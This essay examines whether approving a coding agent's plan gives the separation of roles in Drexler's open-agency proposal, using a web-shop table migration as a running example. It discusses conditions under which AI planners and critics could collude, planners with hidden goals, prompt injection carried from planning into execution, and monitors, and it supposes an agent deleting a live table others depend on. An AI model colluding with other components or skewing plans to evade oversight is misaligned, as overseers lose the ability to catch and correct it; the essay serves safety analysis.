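# Whether plan approval in a single coding agent achieves open-agency separation

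## What happens when a user approves a coding agent's plan?

A coding agent is an AI system that can read and change the files of a software project. In plan approval, the agent first writes a description of the work it would do, and the user decides whether it may go ahead. Claude Code (from Anthropic), Codex (from OpenAI) and Cursor all have a setting for this called plan mode. It is most useful for larger jobs, where a misunderstanding discovered only in the finished code takes a long time to fix.

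### The model and the harness

A language model is a program that takes in text and continues it. The continuation depends on the model's weights, which are learned numbers that stay the same in every session, and on its context, which is the text it has when it produces the next output. In a coding agent, the context holds the conversation so far, the files the agent has opened, the output of its commands and any standing instructions for the project. The model keeps no memory from one output to the next. The programmer Simon Willison calls models stateless in *How coding agents work* and explains that the software around the model has to resend the whole conversation each time to continue it.

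That surrounding software is the harness. It gives the model tools, which are functions such as reading a file or running a command. The model uses a tool by writing a request in an agreed format. The harness extracts the request from the model's text, carries it out and adds the result to the context, and the model then writes its next request. A coding agent is a model and a harness running in this loop. Willison thinks a simple one can be written in a few dozen lines of code, though a good one takes far more work.

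Since the model only writes requests, the harness can refuse a request or ask the user about it first. Claude Code's permission modes determine which actions run without asking the user. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists plan mode and three others. Manual mode asks before file edits and shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). "Accept edits" mode allows file edits and some common filesystem commands but asks about other commands. Auto mode replaces most of the questions with a classifier, a second model that reviews actions before they run.

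### From request to plan

In an invented example, a company runs a web shop whose database has a `logins` table with one row for each customer sign-in. The table has grown awkward over the years, so a developer opens Claude Code in the shop's project and asks the agent to move the login records to a new table with a better layout.

A developer who wants to see a plan before Claude Code edits anything has to choose plan mode. They can press Shift+Tab to cycle through the permission modes until they reach it, type `/plan` before a request to use it for that request only, or make it the default for a project's terminal sessions in the project's settings. Otherwise, a new interactive session in a current version of Claude Code normally starts in auto mode, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, and the agent can begin editing straight away.

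According to *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026), a study of how developers review such plans, an agent in plan mode usually reads the files relevant to the request, searches for whatever depends on them, and runs terminal commands to trace how data moves through the program. In the shop's project, it would search for the word `logins` and open each file that contains it.

Until the user approves a plan, Claude Code instructs the model to propose changes without making them, and the harness blocks edits. The harness does not enforce this block in interactive terminal sessions where the user has made "bypass permissions" available, a mode that skips nearly all checks. In those sessions, the instruction to the model is most of what keeps the project unchanged before approval.

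Plan mode restricts shell commands less strictly than edits to the project's files, because a shell command can either list a folder or empty it. By default, the classifier reviews commands during planning, and those it approves run without prompting the user. If auto mode is unavailable, or the user has turned off its use in planning, the harness prompts the user before running any command outside a built-in read-only set. Plan mode's limits on anything other than edits to the project's files therefore depend on what the classifier or the user approves.

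Then the agent writes the plan. In a lesson for engineers, Anthropic's *Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point*, there is a short sample with headings for the files that change, the order of the work, the risks, and the tests that will prove the result. For the login records, the order of work might run like this:

1. Create a table `login_events` with columns for the customer, the time, the network address and the device.
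2. Copy every row of `logins` into the new table and check that the row counts match.
3. Change the sign-in code and the customer's account page so that they use `login_events`.
4. Update the tests and run them.
5. Delete the table `logins`.

This is a sensible plan, and each step may be right about the shop's own code. But the plan is only safe if no other program reads the old table, and none of the five steps mentions this condition. The agent found two places in the project that use `logins`, and the plan deals with both. Suppose another team has a nightly fraud report in a separate project that also reads `logins`. After step 5, the report stops working. The developer can undo the code edits because Claude Code takes a snapshot of each file before editing it. Anthropic notes that these snapshots cannot cover actions on databases, however, so the old table is lost unless the company has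 a backup.

Developers encounter plans with this weakness in practice. Felder and colleagues interviewed ten software practitioners. One recalled a plan that relied on a dependency the network did not allow; the restriction was documented deep in another team's wiki. Another said that some constraints existed only "in someone's head". A user can read such a plan carefully, find no fault in it, and still miss a constraint that would keep it from working.

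Anthropic's lesson recommends revising a plan until an engineer who has never seen the conversation could implement the change from it. This is a good test of whether the plan's instructions are complete. The five steps above would pass, but an engineer following them would delete the table just as the agent would.

### The approval prompt

When the plan is ready, Claude Code shows it to the user with a choice of answers. Anthropic documents three standard ones:

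- "Yes, and use auto mode" approves the plan and starts the work with few prompts. Most file edits inside the working directory go through at once, and the classifier reviews most other actions.
- "Yes, manually approve edits" approves the plan too, but the user then reviews each edit individually.
- "No, keep planning" leaves the session in plan mode, and the user tells the agent what to change.

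The developer can also press Ctrl+G to open the plan in a text editor and edit it, for instance to delete step 5. An optional setting adds another answer that approves the plan and clears the planning conversation from the context.

The first answer varies with the session. If auto mode is unavailable, it becomes "Yes, auto-accept edits". If the user started the session with bypass permissions enabled, it becomes a switch to that mode, with no further prompts. A "yes" to the same five steps can therefore lead to a review of every edit or to almost no review, depending on which "yes" the developer picks and how the session began. A user can also approve a plan by accident, because Shift+Tab, which otherwise leaves plan mode, approves the plan when the approval prompt is open. To leave without approving, the user has to press Esc first.

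In the harness, approval changes the permission mode. The session leaves plan mode and enters the mode that corresponds to the answer the user chose, and the agent starts editing. The plan remains as text. Felder and colleagues describe a plan as, in effect, a detailed prompt derived from the user's original request and read by both the agent that will execute it and the engineer who checks it.

After a user approves a plan, the harness may still allow actions outside it, because permission modes sort requests by kind and location. With "auto-accept edits", the agent may change nearly any file in the working directory, whether or not the file appears in the plan. Auto mode is similarly permissive about file edits there, although the classifier blocks an action it reviews if the action goes beyond what the user asked for. The plan guides the model only through its context, as any other instruction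 would.

For the developer with the login table, the choice of answer affects how much of the work they see, but makes little difference to whether they catch the assumption. In auto mode, the agent may ask nothing more after the approval prompt until it finishes, because the mode also encourages it to continue without asking for clarification. Anthropic warns against using auto mode in place of review for sensitive operations, and deleting a table seems to be one. With manual approval, the developer sees each edit to the sign-in code, but every edit matches the plan and none mentions the fraud report.

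A developer has a better chance of catching problems before approving the plan. The engineers' lesson from Anthropic suggests asking the agent what the change could break, which step is the riskiest, and which alternatives it passed over, though the approval prompt does not require these questions. A developer who asks what deleting `logins` could break might well learn that the agent has looked only at this project.

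Codex and Cursor use the same workflow with small differences. OpenAI's *Best practices* recommends Codex's plan mode for tasks that are complex, ambiguous or hard to describe. Codex gathers context and asks clarifying questions before it settles on a plan. The user then chooses between "Yes, implement this plan" and "No, stay in Plan mode", as a lesson on the programming-tutorial site Real Python shows. Cursor's agent also asks questions and researches the code, and the user edits the plan in the chat or as a file, then clicks to start the build. If the result is not what the user wanted, Cursor's *Plan Mode* recommends reverting the changes, making the plan more specific and running it again. This works well for code, but reverting code changes would not restore a deleted database table.

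### Several documents, several approvals

Some tools ask for approval more than once. These tools use specification-driven development, in which the agent writes a series of documents, starting with the purpose of the change and ending with a list of tasks. The user reviews each document before the agent writes the next.

Kiro, a coding tool from Amazon, produces three files. The first holds the requirements, written as user stories and statements of the form "when this happens, the system shall do that". In Kiro's Requirements-First Workflow, the user confirms the requirements before the agent writes the second file, a technical design. The user then reviews the design before turning to the third file, the task list. For features the user already understands well, Kiro offers a Quick Spec, which generates all three files in one pass without approval gates.

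Spec Kit, an open-source toolkit from GitHub, brings a similar process to existing agents, including Claude Code and Codex. GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* (2025) sets out four phases (specify, plan, tasks, implement) and tells the user to check the result of each before moving on. Its rationale is that a vague request forces the model to guess at many unstated requirements, and users often discover the wrong guesses only deep into the implementation. The current version, described in GitHub's *Quick Start Guide*, adds commands that ask the user about anything underspecified, look for conflicts and gaps across the documents, and finally compare the finished code with the specification, plan and tasks.

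In the login records example, this would create more chances for the missing fact to come up. Writing a requirements document might lead someone to specify that every program that uses login data must keep working. Asking what else reads the table would reveal the fraud report if the developer knew about it. The consistency check is less likely to help because it compares the documents only with one another, so it would miss the fraud report if all three documents left it out.

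Extra approvals do not by themselves involve anyone new. Usually the coding agent drafts each document and implements the result, and the same user approves every stage. A team can involve other people, and Kiro suggests reviewing the requirements with a product manager and the design with the engineering team. In the shop, an engineer who knew about the fraud report would quickly catch the problem. But a single user can approve every stage without consulting anyone else.

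Plan mode and longer workflows like it resemble open agency, an AI safety proposal by the researcher Eric Drexler. In his model, consequential tasks go to an organisation of AI systems under human guidance. Diverse models propose plans, diverse critics help choose among them, and diverse agents carry out the chosen actions under independent monitoring. Drexler defines these as roles and relationships, and allows that large, highly capable models could fill any or all of them. In the shop example, one model wrote one plan, one developer approved it, and the same model began to edit. Does that approval step provide the separation that open agency calls for?

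## What safety benefits is separating planning, choosing and execution meant to bring?

Many discussions of AI risk assume that an AI system is a single agent that works out what to do and then does it. Drexler calls this a unitary agent and offers open agency as an alternative. He compares the two on goals, plans, actions and control.

A unitary agent has its own goals, which by default include gaining power. Its plans may stay inside the system, unreadable to anyone. It acts on those plans itself, possibly against opposition, and people trying to control it face a powerful and perhaps deceptive agent. An open agency divides this work among separate roles. People supply the goals as prompts to several generative models (models that produce text or other output on request), and execution proceeds in small steps so that monitoring can show where the plan needs to change.

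### The four roles

In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), Drexler divides a large task into four roles:

- Proposing is a task for generative models, which compete to write good plans and good criticism.
- Choosing is a task for people. AI systems advise them and compete to identify problems with the options.
- Executing is a series of small tasks for specialised agents, which compete to deliver reliable results on schedule and within budget.
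- Overseeing is a task for specialised AI systems that monitor such things as spending, milestones and compliance with regulations. They report to people, who can update the plan.

The model for this separation is the ordinary human organisation. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later restatement of the idea, Drexler points out that spacecraft reach the Moon even though no single person understands everything about a space mission and no unified agent controls it.

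In the web shop with the awkward `logins` table, three models might each draft a way to move the login records, with one draft keeping the old table for a month. A critic would search the company's other projects for programs that read `logins` and find the fraud report. The developer would read the drafts and the criticism and pick the plan that keeps the old table. One agent would copy the rows, another would change the sign-in code, and a monitor would watch for database queries that still reach the old table. The critic and the monitor give the company two more chances to learn about the fraud report before it breaks than it would have with one agent and one plan.

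Drexler does not recommend separating planning, choosing and execution for every task. For narrow tasks with fast decisions, such as board games or driving, he thinks unitary agents may be efficient and unproblematic. He has in mind long projects that need several skills, such as building a factory or developing a drug. Software tasks range from renaming a variable, which hardly needs the separation, to deleting a live database table without a backup, which might justify it.

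### How each benefit should arise

Drexler supports his claims with argument and comparisons to human institutions, and reports no experiments. Whether a system gets a benefit therefore depends on whether it contains the mechanism that should produce it.

One claimed benefit is that people can read the plans. In an open agency, the plan must pass from the planner to whoever judges it and carries it out, so it must exist outside the planner in a form they can use. In online comments, Drexler accepts that models may exchange material people cannot interpret while they generate and test proposals, as long as the resulting proposal is clear and its explanation stands up to scrutiny. He also warns that people may be unable to interpret a message even when it is in human language. The plan for the login records was readable, but its flaw was still easy to miss, so someone has to question a written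 plan as well as read it.

If the planners produce more plans than anyone needs, people can reject a bad one without having to wait for another. Drexler expects people to discard most proposals in routine operation. Comparing several plans may also reveal a risk that a reader of a single plan would miss.

But selection alone gives people limited influence over a plan. A choice among *N* plans conveys at most log₂ *N* bits of information, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Choosing among four plans conveys at most two bits, and choosing among four billion conveys at most about 32, the equivalent of about four typed characters. A plan for a serious task may run to thousands of characters. Written criticism that the planner has to address can convey far more than a choice, so an open agency needs feedback as well as selection.

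Drexler's answer to power seeking is to limit an agent's time and budget. Many AI safety researchers worry that almost any open-ended goal would give a capable agent reasons to acquire resources and avoid shutdown. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler accepts this for systems that persistently pursue unbounded goals, but argues that a job with a deadline and a budget is different because doing it well means using few resources. This only works if training rewards the agent for keeping to the limits or software enforces them. A developer can also put a deadline and a spending cap on a unitary agent, so this benefit does not strictly require separate roles.

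An open agency's goals should be easy to change because people supply them in prompts. A goal-driven agent may defend its goals, while a planning model, on Drexler's account, responds to whatever goal the prompt contains. Sensible plans also include arrangements for revising them, so correction is a normal part of the work. This assumes that the planner has no goal of its own that survives a change of prompt. Drexler wrote in 2023 that large language models were not goal-seeking agents, though he acknowledged that they can simulate characters who threaten their perceived enemies. Training on whole tasks may weaken the assumption further. Dividing a system into parts also doesn't guarantee flexibility, since corporations have many parts and can still resist a change of purpose.

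Drexler also expects an open agency to tolerate faults, because no single component decides the outcome. This tolerance depends heavily on the components failing independently. Suppose each critic has an even chance of spotting a fatal flaw in a plan. If five critics succeed or fail independently, the chance that all of them miss it is (1/2)⁵, or about 3%. If the five always succeed or fail together, the chance is still 50%.

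Small steps give another kind of tolerance by limiting the damage from a flaw that every critic missed. If step 5 had renamed `logins` and waited a week before deleting it, the fraud report would still have failed, but the developer could have restored the old name in a minute.

### Conditions that help or hinder collusion

Critics are of little use if they collude with the planner to get a bad plan through. Drexler discussed this risk in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* reprints the argument. The argument concerns question-answering systems far more capable than people, any of which might try to deceive. It also applies to planners because an answer can be a plan. Drexler lists conditions that make collusion easier or harder, and design practices that he thinks builders have good reasons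 to adopt anyway.

| | Helps collusion | Hinders collusion | Matching design practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | Few | Many | Several different systems propose answers |
| Effect of defectors | Partial collusion is enough | Collusion fails unless it is complete | Any one of several critics can expose a bad answer |
| Similarity | Shared histories and objectives | Different histories, adversarial objectives | Proposers and critics compete |
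| Communication | Free between any two actors | Only through limited channels | Designers connect components sparingly |
| Repeated interaction | Many rounds with visible actions | Single decisions with limited visibility | Fixed models take each problem without a memory of earlier ones |
| Shared knowledge | All actors know the conditions above | Actors lack strategically relevant knowledge | Training supplies information for the task and often omits the wider circumstances |

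These conditions reinforce one another. Collusion is harder to sustain among twenty actors than between two, because all twenty must stay silent if a single defector can expose them. Actors can reward cooperation and punish betrayal over many rounds only if they remember earlier ones. Although Drexler wrote the list with deception in mind, similarity also matters for honest mistakes, because two reviewers with the same training can overlook the same fraud report.

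Copies of one model are a hard case for this scheme because their weights are identical. Drexler accepts that copies will give the same answer to the same input, and that they might also give deceptive answers that support each other when their inputs differ. For some purposes, he says, a designer must treat several copies as a single source of information. But he also says that limits on communication can prevent any coordination that requires new shared knowledge, and that an auditor can rerun a copy from a saved state many times to see how else it might have behaved.

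### One model in every role

Open agency does not need a separate system for each role, because in Drexler's words, division of labour "does not imply division of competence". His original description refers to models in the plural. He later writes about what he calls role architectures, which are workflows that divide a task among AI systems in defined roles, and there he considers a single model that fills every role.

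He argues that a capable general model makes separation easy. Similar roles may need only different prompts, and cross-checks require computing time rather than paid staff. If one model can do everything, he suggests, it could also build and fill the roles in a structure that people can inspect.

A coding agent therefore does not fail Drexler's standard just because the same model writes the plan and carries it out. But Drexler still sets many other requirements when one model fills every role. Each role is a short, separate task with designated inputs and a limited range of actions, and by default the model starts it without memory of earlier tasks. If the work needs lasting memory, Drexler wants it kept in records that people can interpret and audit. Software around the model can assign it opposing roles, such as proposer and critic. People choose among proposals, with AI helping to evaluate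 and explain them. Each proposal, evaluation or action has low stakes, and the agency carries out plans in small steps that can be reviewed and revised.

It is less clear that one model can supply the diverse critics that open agency also calls for. A fresh session of the same model can have different instructions and information. In the shop, a critic with the database's query log in its context could find the fraud report even if it had the same weights as the planner. It would probably help less with a mistake that comes from the weights, such as a habit of treating a table as unused when no code in the project mentions it.

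Using one model for every role therefore weakens some benefits of separation more than others. A single model can still produce readable plans and work in small steps within a budget. But catching the planner's mistakes requires a judge that doesn't share them, and giving the same model a new prompt may not be enough to create one.

### Six tests for a product

Drexler's requirements suggest six questions to ask about any tool that puts a plan between a request and its execution:

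1. Does the person choosing see several plans that differ in substance, and can they refuse them all?
2. Does someone or something examine the plans before the choice whose errors, information and incentives do not come from the planner?
3. Does a person make the choice, with the critics' findings and the plan's reasons and risks in view?
4. Do planning, criticism and execution run as separate short tasks, each with only the inputs it needs, and with no memory between them except records that people can read?
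5. Does software outside the model hold execution to the approved actions, time and budget?
6. Does the work proceed in small steps, with an independent monitor that can stop it and reopen the plan before any damage becomes hard to undo?

A tool built on a single model could in principle pass all six tests. Test 2 would be the hardest, because the independence would have to come from outside the model, such as from the user, a colleague or automatic checks that the model did not write. A bare "yes" from a user partly satisfies test 3 but does not settle the other five.

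### Would capable systems cooperate anyway?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned of catastrophe from advanced AI, doubts that a clever arrangement of roles can keep capable systems from cooperating. He imagines twenty entities, all much smarter than people, that would each do better by cooperating than by betraying one another. He thinks it is hubris to expect a human designer to make them betray one another anyway. They could predict one another's reasoning and cooperate with any entity likely to cooperate in return, but people could not take part because they cannot model the entities well enough. Giving two systems exactly opposite goals might set them against each other, but Yudkowsky thinks this would take far more control over an AI's goals than current training provides.

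The consequences of discovery could encourage systems to expose a deception rather than hide it, if people stop using every system that took part but keep the one that exposed it.

Drexler replied that Yudkowsky's scenario was not an argument against his proposal. He thinks that dismissing a promising approach requires something like a theorem, and that general talk of "smart entities" is far from one. He added that defectors make large conspiracies difficult even among people, and that designers can deliberately make AI systems differ. Yudkowsky accepted that relatively weak systems might fail to cooperate with each other, but asked what anyone could do with them before stronger ones arrived. Drexler answered that such systems could excel at bounded work, such as engineering design and simulated attacks that test defences, and so help people build strong defences before then.

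Part of this dispute is about the burden of proof. Drexler claims that there are arrangements in which collusion fails, so an example of one in which it succeeds does not refute him. But anyone building a product has to pick one arrangement, and even if Drexler is right, they can't assume that collusion fails in the one they picked.

*An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, an early draft of a research plan that davidad has since replaced with Safeguarded AI, separates learning about the world, planning and acting. His main concern about collusion is the number of parties. In answers posted below the draft, he finds Drexler's case on collusion convincing but thinks it requires careful design and large ensembles. He agrees with Yudkowsky that the probability of collusion between two unconstrained players probably approaches 1 as they become superintelligent, and gives the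 example of safety via debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. His design also relies on algorithms in which AI guesses affect how fast a checker works but not whether its result is correct, which gives those AI components little opportunity to coordinate.

This warning is about pairs of AI systems and does not carry over directly to a model and its user, because the user has no reason to help deceive themselves. With one model and one user, the weakness is simply that there may be nobody else to catch a fault the user misses. Adding an AI reviewer helps with ordinary mistakes if the reviewer's errors differ from the planner's. It also creates the pair that worries davidad, but only if both systems are able and inclined to collude.

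### Does one component keep the whole problem?

Nate Soares raises a different difficulty in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*. He criticizes Drexler's earlier idea of dividing a large problem among AI services that each handle a fragment of it. He writes the criticism as a dialogue with an "imaginary" Drexler and warns that he may be misrepresenting the real one.

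Soares sees two likely outcomes. Either the separate services fail to capture what matters about intelligence and are too weak to be relevant, or one of them ends up with enough general intelligence to pose the whole alignment problem (getting an AI system to pursue what people intend) on its own. In both cases, he thinks the plan is an attempt to avoid the central problem without solving it.

The planner is an obvious candidate for that component, because it may be hard to train a strong general planner without also giving it goals of its own, and such a planner could skew its proposals towards those goals.

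When Soares's passage came up in the discussion of davidad's draft, Drexler answered that Soares had confused the model of AI services with Drexler's argument about collusion. That argument does not assume any component has limited intelligence. According to the argument, collusion is fragile even among highly capable systems, under conditions that builders can create quite naturally.

In his own design, davidad puts the general intelligence in the planning stage. He would direct it by writing formal specifications of the desired result and checking its output against them. He concedes that if the central problem is building a system humanity could defer to forever, his approach avoids that problem. He describes the approach as a compromise for a world with little time.

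Both answers rely less on the planner and more on whatever judges its plans. That is an improvement if judging a plan is easier than writing one and the judge has the relevant facts. It helps less in the shop example, where a plan that breaks the fraud report would still meet a specification that left the report out. Similarly, if the judge is a user who cannot tell a good plan from a bad one, the outcome still depends on the planner, as Soares would predict.

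### Planning does not stop when execution starts

A practical objection to separating planning from execution is that an agent has to think while it acts. Suppose the row counts in step 2 do not match because `logins` contains duplicates. The agent can drop the duplicates, keep them or stop and ask. Whichever it picks, it makes a planning decision during execution, and the developer approved the plan before anyone knew the question would arise.

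One reply is that finding a good next action is different from deciding to take it. One component could suggest each action during the work while another decides whether it should happen. Drexler's model does not require a complete plan in advance. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, the overseeing role sends results back to people, who can then update the plan. On this reading, separation depends on who proposes, judges and carries out each decision, whenever it comes up. A single approval at the start covers only the decisions already in the plan.

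The remaining difficulty is deciding how many choices the executing agent should send back to the planners and critics. Sending back every small choice would slow the work so much that people in a hurry would prefer a unitary agent, while sending back none would leave the executing agent to do much of the planning without review. Drexler's approach is to keep the stakes of each action low, so that an agent's own choices can do little harm. For the duplicate rows, the agent might be allowed to write to `login_events` but not to change `logins`.

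## What do the planning and execution phases of one agent share?

When the developer in the shop approves the plan for the login records, Claude Code lifts its block on edits and the agent continues in the same session. It still has the developer's request, the planning conversation, the project's standing instructions, any notes the model saved in earlier sessions and, normally, the same weights. All of this can help the agent do the work properly, but it can also carry the plan's false assumption, that no other program reads the `logins` table, through to step 5.

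### The user's request

Both phases start from the developer's instruction to move the login records. The developer knows exactly what this instruction contains, and an agent that still has the original words can check a doubtful step against them.

The wording of the request can also cause the same mistake in both phases. "Move" suggests that nothing should stay behind. The developer checks the plan against the same request before deciding whether to approve it, so a wrong idea in the request can get through planning, approval and execution without review by anyone who started from a different idea.

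Developers usually add requirements during planning. For example, the developer might say in the chat that the old table has to stay until Friday. When a conversation gets too long, the harness shortens it, a step called compaction. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, an instruction given only in the conversation can be lost during compaction. Anthropic recommends adding such instructions to the project's main instruction file, which Claude Code rereads from disk afterward.

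### What the agent read while planning

By default, the agent begins execution with the files, command output and search results from planning still in the conversation. This saves time because it doesn't have to reopen the same files, but it also preserves its first interpretation of them. In this project, the search for `logins` found two places, and the agent concluded that only those two use the table. Nothing in the approval step prompts it to reconsider that conclusion.

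The developer sees less of this material than the model does. According to Anthropic's settings reference, Claude Code normally collapses each tool call to a short summary, such as the command and the number of lines it returned. Pressing Ctrl+O shows the details. A developer who examined the search closely could notice that it covered only one project, but the five steps don't include the scope of the search.

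A file or web page that the agent reads while planning can contain text written to look like instructions to the agent, an attack called prompt injection. This text can do less harm during planning, when the harness blocks edits, but it is still in the context after approval, when the agent can change files.

Claude Code partly defends against injected instructions that arrive through a subagent, a helper that works in its own context and sends back a report. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, the harness scans each report and flags text that imitates its own messages or mentions permission settings. The scan doesn't judge whether the text is malicious. If a session kept only the plan, an injected instruction could carry over into execution only as part of the plan, where the user would have a chance to read it.

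The shared conversation may also shrink as the work goes on. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes this in OpenDev, an open-source coding agent. Once the context is 80% full, the harness replaces older tool results with short references. At 99%, a model summarises the conversation. An agent that reaches step 5 late in a long session might still have a record that it searched for `logins`, but not the results that show where it looked.

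### Memory and project instructions

Claude Code loads two kinds of saved text at the start of every conversation. The first is CLAUDE.md files, which hold instructions such as coding standards and build commands. People usually write these files, although the agent can draft one, and Anthropic notes that Claude Code can read a repository's AGENTS.md files instead. The second is auto memory, notes the model writes for later sessions. It is on by default and covers the user's preferences, corrections, and facts about the project that aren't evident from the code.

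Both kinds remain available after approval and return in the next session, so starting a new one doesn't remove a mistaken note. Suppose the developer once said that the shop's team owns the customer tables, and the model saved this as "only the shop uses the customer tables". Later plans for that project on the same machine, and their execution, could start from that error. Correct notes last just as long, so if someone had mentioned the fraud report and the model had saved that, both phases would have had a good chance of leaving the table alone.

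The user can inspect all of this, because the notes are plain text files, `/memory` opens them, and `/context` lists the memory files that Claude Code loaded into the session. This fits Drexler's requirement that lasting memory be in records people can read and audit. But a user can approve a plan without looking at any of these files. Anthropic also describes both kinds of text as context that the model may not always follow, so a line in CLAUDE.md that forbids deleting tables would make step 5 less likely but not impossible.

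### Weights, habits and goals

The weights are the hardest shared component for a user to inspect. The user can see which model is running, but not what it tends to overlook. A tendency in the weights can affect both the plan and its execution in the same way, even if the two phases share no text.

This can defeat a second check, as in the case of the login records. Suppose the model tends to treat a table as unused when no code in the project mentions it. By the time the agent reaches step 5, step 3 has changed both places that used `logins`. If the agent searches the project again before deleting the table, it may find no mention of `logins`, and a model with this tendency would probably take that as confirmation that deletion is safe.

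Shared weights also help in practice, because a model is likely to interpret a terse step in much the same way when it carries it out as when it wrote it. But the developer may then not notice vague wording, because it causes the agent no trouble. The developer might take "update the tests" to mean adding tests for the new table, while the agent means changing the old tests until they pass. A different model might find the step unclear and ask.

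An agent's goals can come from its context or its weights. The user's request is a goal in the context, and the user can change it. Training may also give the model a tendency, such as treating a job as unfinished while any old code or data remains. That tendency could put step 5 in the plan and later make the agent more inclined to carry it out. Training on whole tasks may also reward both phases for the same final result. Clearing the conversation doesn't change the weights, so any such effects of training would remain.

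### Four ways to hand over a plan

In the simplest arrangement, which is the default in Claude Code, the same conversation continues from planning into execution. The agent keeps everything described so far, except what compaction removes.

A second arrangement clears the conversation but keeps the plan. In Claude Code, the `showClearContextOnPlanAccept` setting, which is off by default, adds this choice to the approval prompt. Anthropic says the agent then implements "from the plan alone", but project instructions and memory notes should still be present because Claude Code loads them at the start of every conversation. Anthropic says it offers this choice because planning can use a lot of context, and the menu shows how much, so any gain in independence is a side effect.

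OpenDev uses a third arrangement, in which the main agent starts a subagent called Planner to write the plan. Planner has no earlier messages in its context and only read-only tools. It explores the code and writes a file with seven sections: the goal, the context, files to modify, files to create, implementation steps, ways to verify the result, and risks. The main agent shows the file to the user, who can approve it or ask for a revision. After approval, the main agent carries out the plan with its full set of tools.

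Bui adopted this design after an earlier one proved brittle. OpenDev used to switch the main agent into a restricted planning state, but the agent sometimes failed to leave it and someone had to intervene. The new design also makes the ban on writing firmer, because the Planner has no tools that write to the project and the harness doesn't have to catch and refuse write requests. The main agent and the Planner normally run on the same weights, although a user can assign the Planner a different model.

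Claude Code has a Plan subagent too, but it only does research for the main agent, which presents the plan. The subagent starts without the CLAUDE.md files or the memory notes, which keeps research fast and cheap. In the shop, a line in CLAUDE.md about the fraud report would not reach the subagent that searches for `logins` unless the main agent repeated it in the assignment. The main agent would still have that line when it read the subagent's findings, so it might notice that they left out the fraud report. It could miss the omission if the findings said only that two files use the table.

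In the fourth arrangement, one model plans and another executes. Claude Code offers this as `opusplan`, which uses Anthropic's Opus model in plan mode and switches to Sonnet for execution. On Anthropic's own service, these are currently Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, according to Anthropic's *Model configuration*. The aim is to combine Opus's reasoning with Sonnet's efficiency. If an organisation blocks every Opus model, `opusplan` uses Sonnet for both phases. A session on Haiku, Anthropic's smallest current model, normally switches to Sonnet for planning, so planning and execution can use different weights even in ordinary plan mode.

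The table shows what the executing agent has in common with the planner in each arrangement.

| Shared thing | Same conversation | Context cleared | Planning subagent (OpenDev) | Two models (`opusplan`) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | Kept in full | Kept only as the plan restates it | Main agent keeps the original | Kept in full |
| Material read during planning | Kept until compaction | Removed | Removed, except what the plan file includes | Kept until compaction |
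| Memory and project instructions | Kept | Probably reloaded | Depends on what the harness gives the planner | Kept |
| Weights | Same | Same | Same by default | Different |
| Habits and goals in the weights | Same | Same | Same by default | May differ |
| The plan and its assumptions | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |

Opus and Sonnet come from the same company, so they may well share some tendencies. A second model can review a plan, but `opusplan` doesn't include such a review before the user decides. Sonnet receives the plan after the user has approved it, as work to carry out.

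### What a continuous conversation preserves

Some of what the phases share is worth keeping. Anthropic recommends staying in the main conversation when several phases, such as planning, implementation and testing, depend on much of the same context. A subagent that starts without that context may need time to gather information the main agent already has.

An agent that knows why the plan contains a step can also notice when the reason no longer holds. Suppose the plan has the agent copy the login records only once because the developer said during planning that the shop would be closed to customers that night. While copying the rows, the agent sees a sign-in from a minute ago. If it still has the planning conversation, it can recognise that the shop is open, and stop. If it has only the five steps, it may finish the copy and go on to change the sign-in code. Step 5 would then delete the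 `logins` table, including any sign-ins recorded there between the copy and the code change.

In the fraud report case, too, the conversation contains both the search results that misled the agent and the command that shows how narrow the search was. Clearing the context removes both. The executing agent is then told to delete a table, but it can't tell whether anyone checked what else reads that table unless it investigates for itself.

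A plan that states its assumptions would reduce this conflict between independence and continuity. Step 5 could include a sentence such as "This assumes that no other program reads `logins`; the search covered only this project." The developer could object to the assumption before approving the plan, and an agent that hadn't seen the planning conversation could test it before deleting anything. Such sentences could go in OpenDev's context and risks sections, but the Planner can only write down assumptions it has noticed.

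### Shared error without a conspiracy

The two phases can fail together through deliberate coordination or ordinary shared error. In deliberate coordination, the planner writes a plan that serves a purpose the user would reject, and the executor recognises that purpose and pursues it. In shared error, both phases make the same mistake without concealing anything.

*AI Safety Without Trusting AI* lists conditions that make deliberate coordination easier, and a continuous conversation meets most of them. It has only two phases, both normally use the same weights, and nearly everything written during planning can be read during execution. The work also continues for many steps with visible results. Calling the phases two parties is even a little misleading, since a model that pursued a hidden purpose during planning could simply continue to pursue it during execution.

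Clearing the context limits what passes from planning to execution to the plan and any notes that reload. This is an improvement because the user can read and edit the plan, but a plan can still carry a lot of information, since it may run to thousands of characters. A planning subagent restricts communication in a similar way and also limits what the planner can do to the project. Using a different model for each phase makes the phases less alike but does not restrict what passes between them. Auto memory works against all three measures because it lets one session leave notes for later ones. None of the four adds a critic that could expose a bad plan.

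This comparison shows where coordination would be easier, but it isn't evidence that current coding agents coordinate. Even without such evidence, shared error is enough reason not to treat the phases as independent. For example, the planner might overlook an outside program in 10 of every 100 jobs like this one, and the executor, working alone, might do so equally often. If their mistakes were independent, both would overlook the program in about 1 job in 100. If the executor repeated nine out of ten of the planner's oversights, both would miss it in 9 jobs, close to the 10 they would miss if they agreed perfectly.

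The real executor may do worse than this calculation suggests, because the calculation assumes that the executor looks for mistakes in the plan, but its job after approval is to carry the plan out.

### Plan mode against the six tests

The six tests drawn from Drexler's requirements cover more than what the phases share. The scores below are for Claude Code's plan mode in a continuous conversation, with notes on how the other arrangements change them.

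| Test | Plan mode, same conversation | What the other arrangements change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The user sees several different plans and can refuse them all | Partly: the user can refuse, but normally sees one plan | Nothing |
| 2. An independent judge examines the plans before the choice | No, unless the user arranges it | Nothing: the second model in `opusplan` begins after approval |
| 3. A person chooses with criticism, reasons and risks in view | Partly: a person chooses, but no critic has to report first | OpenDev's plan has a section on risks, which the planner writes |
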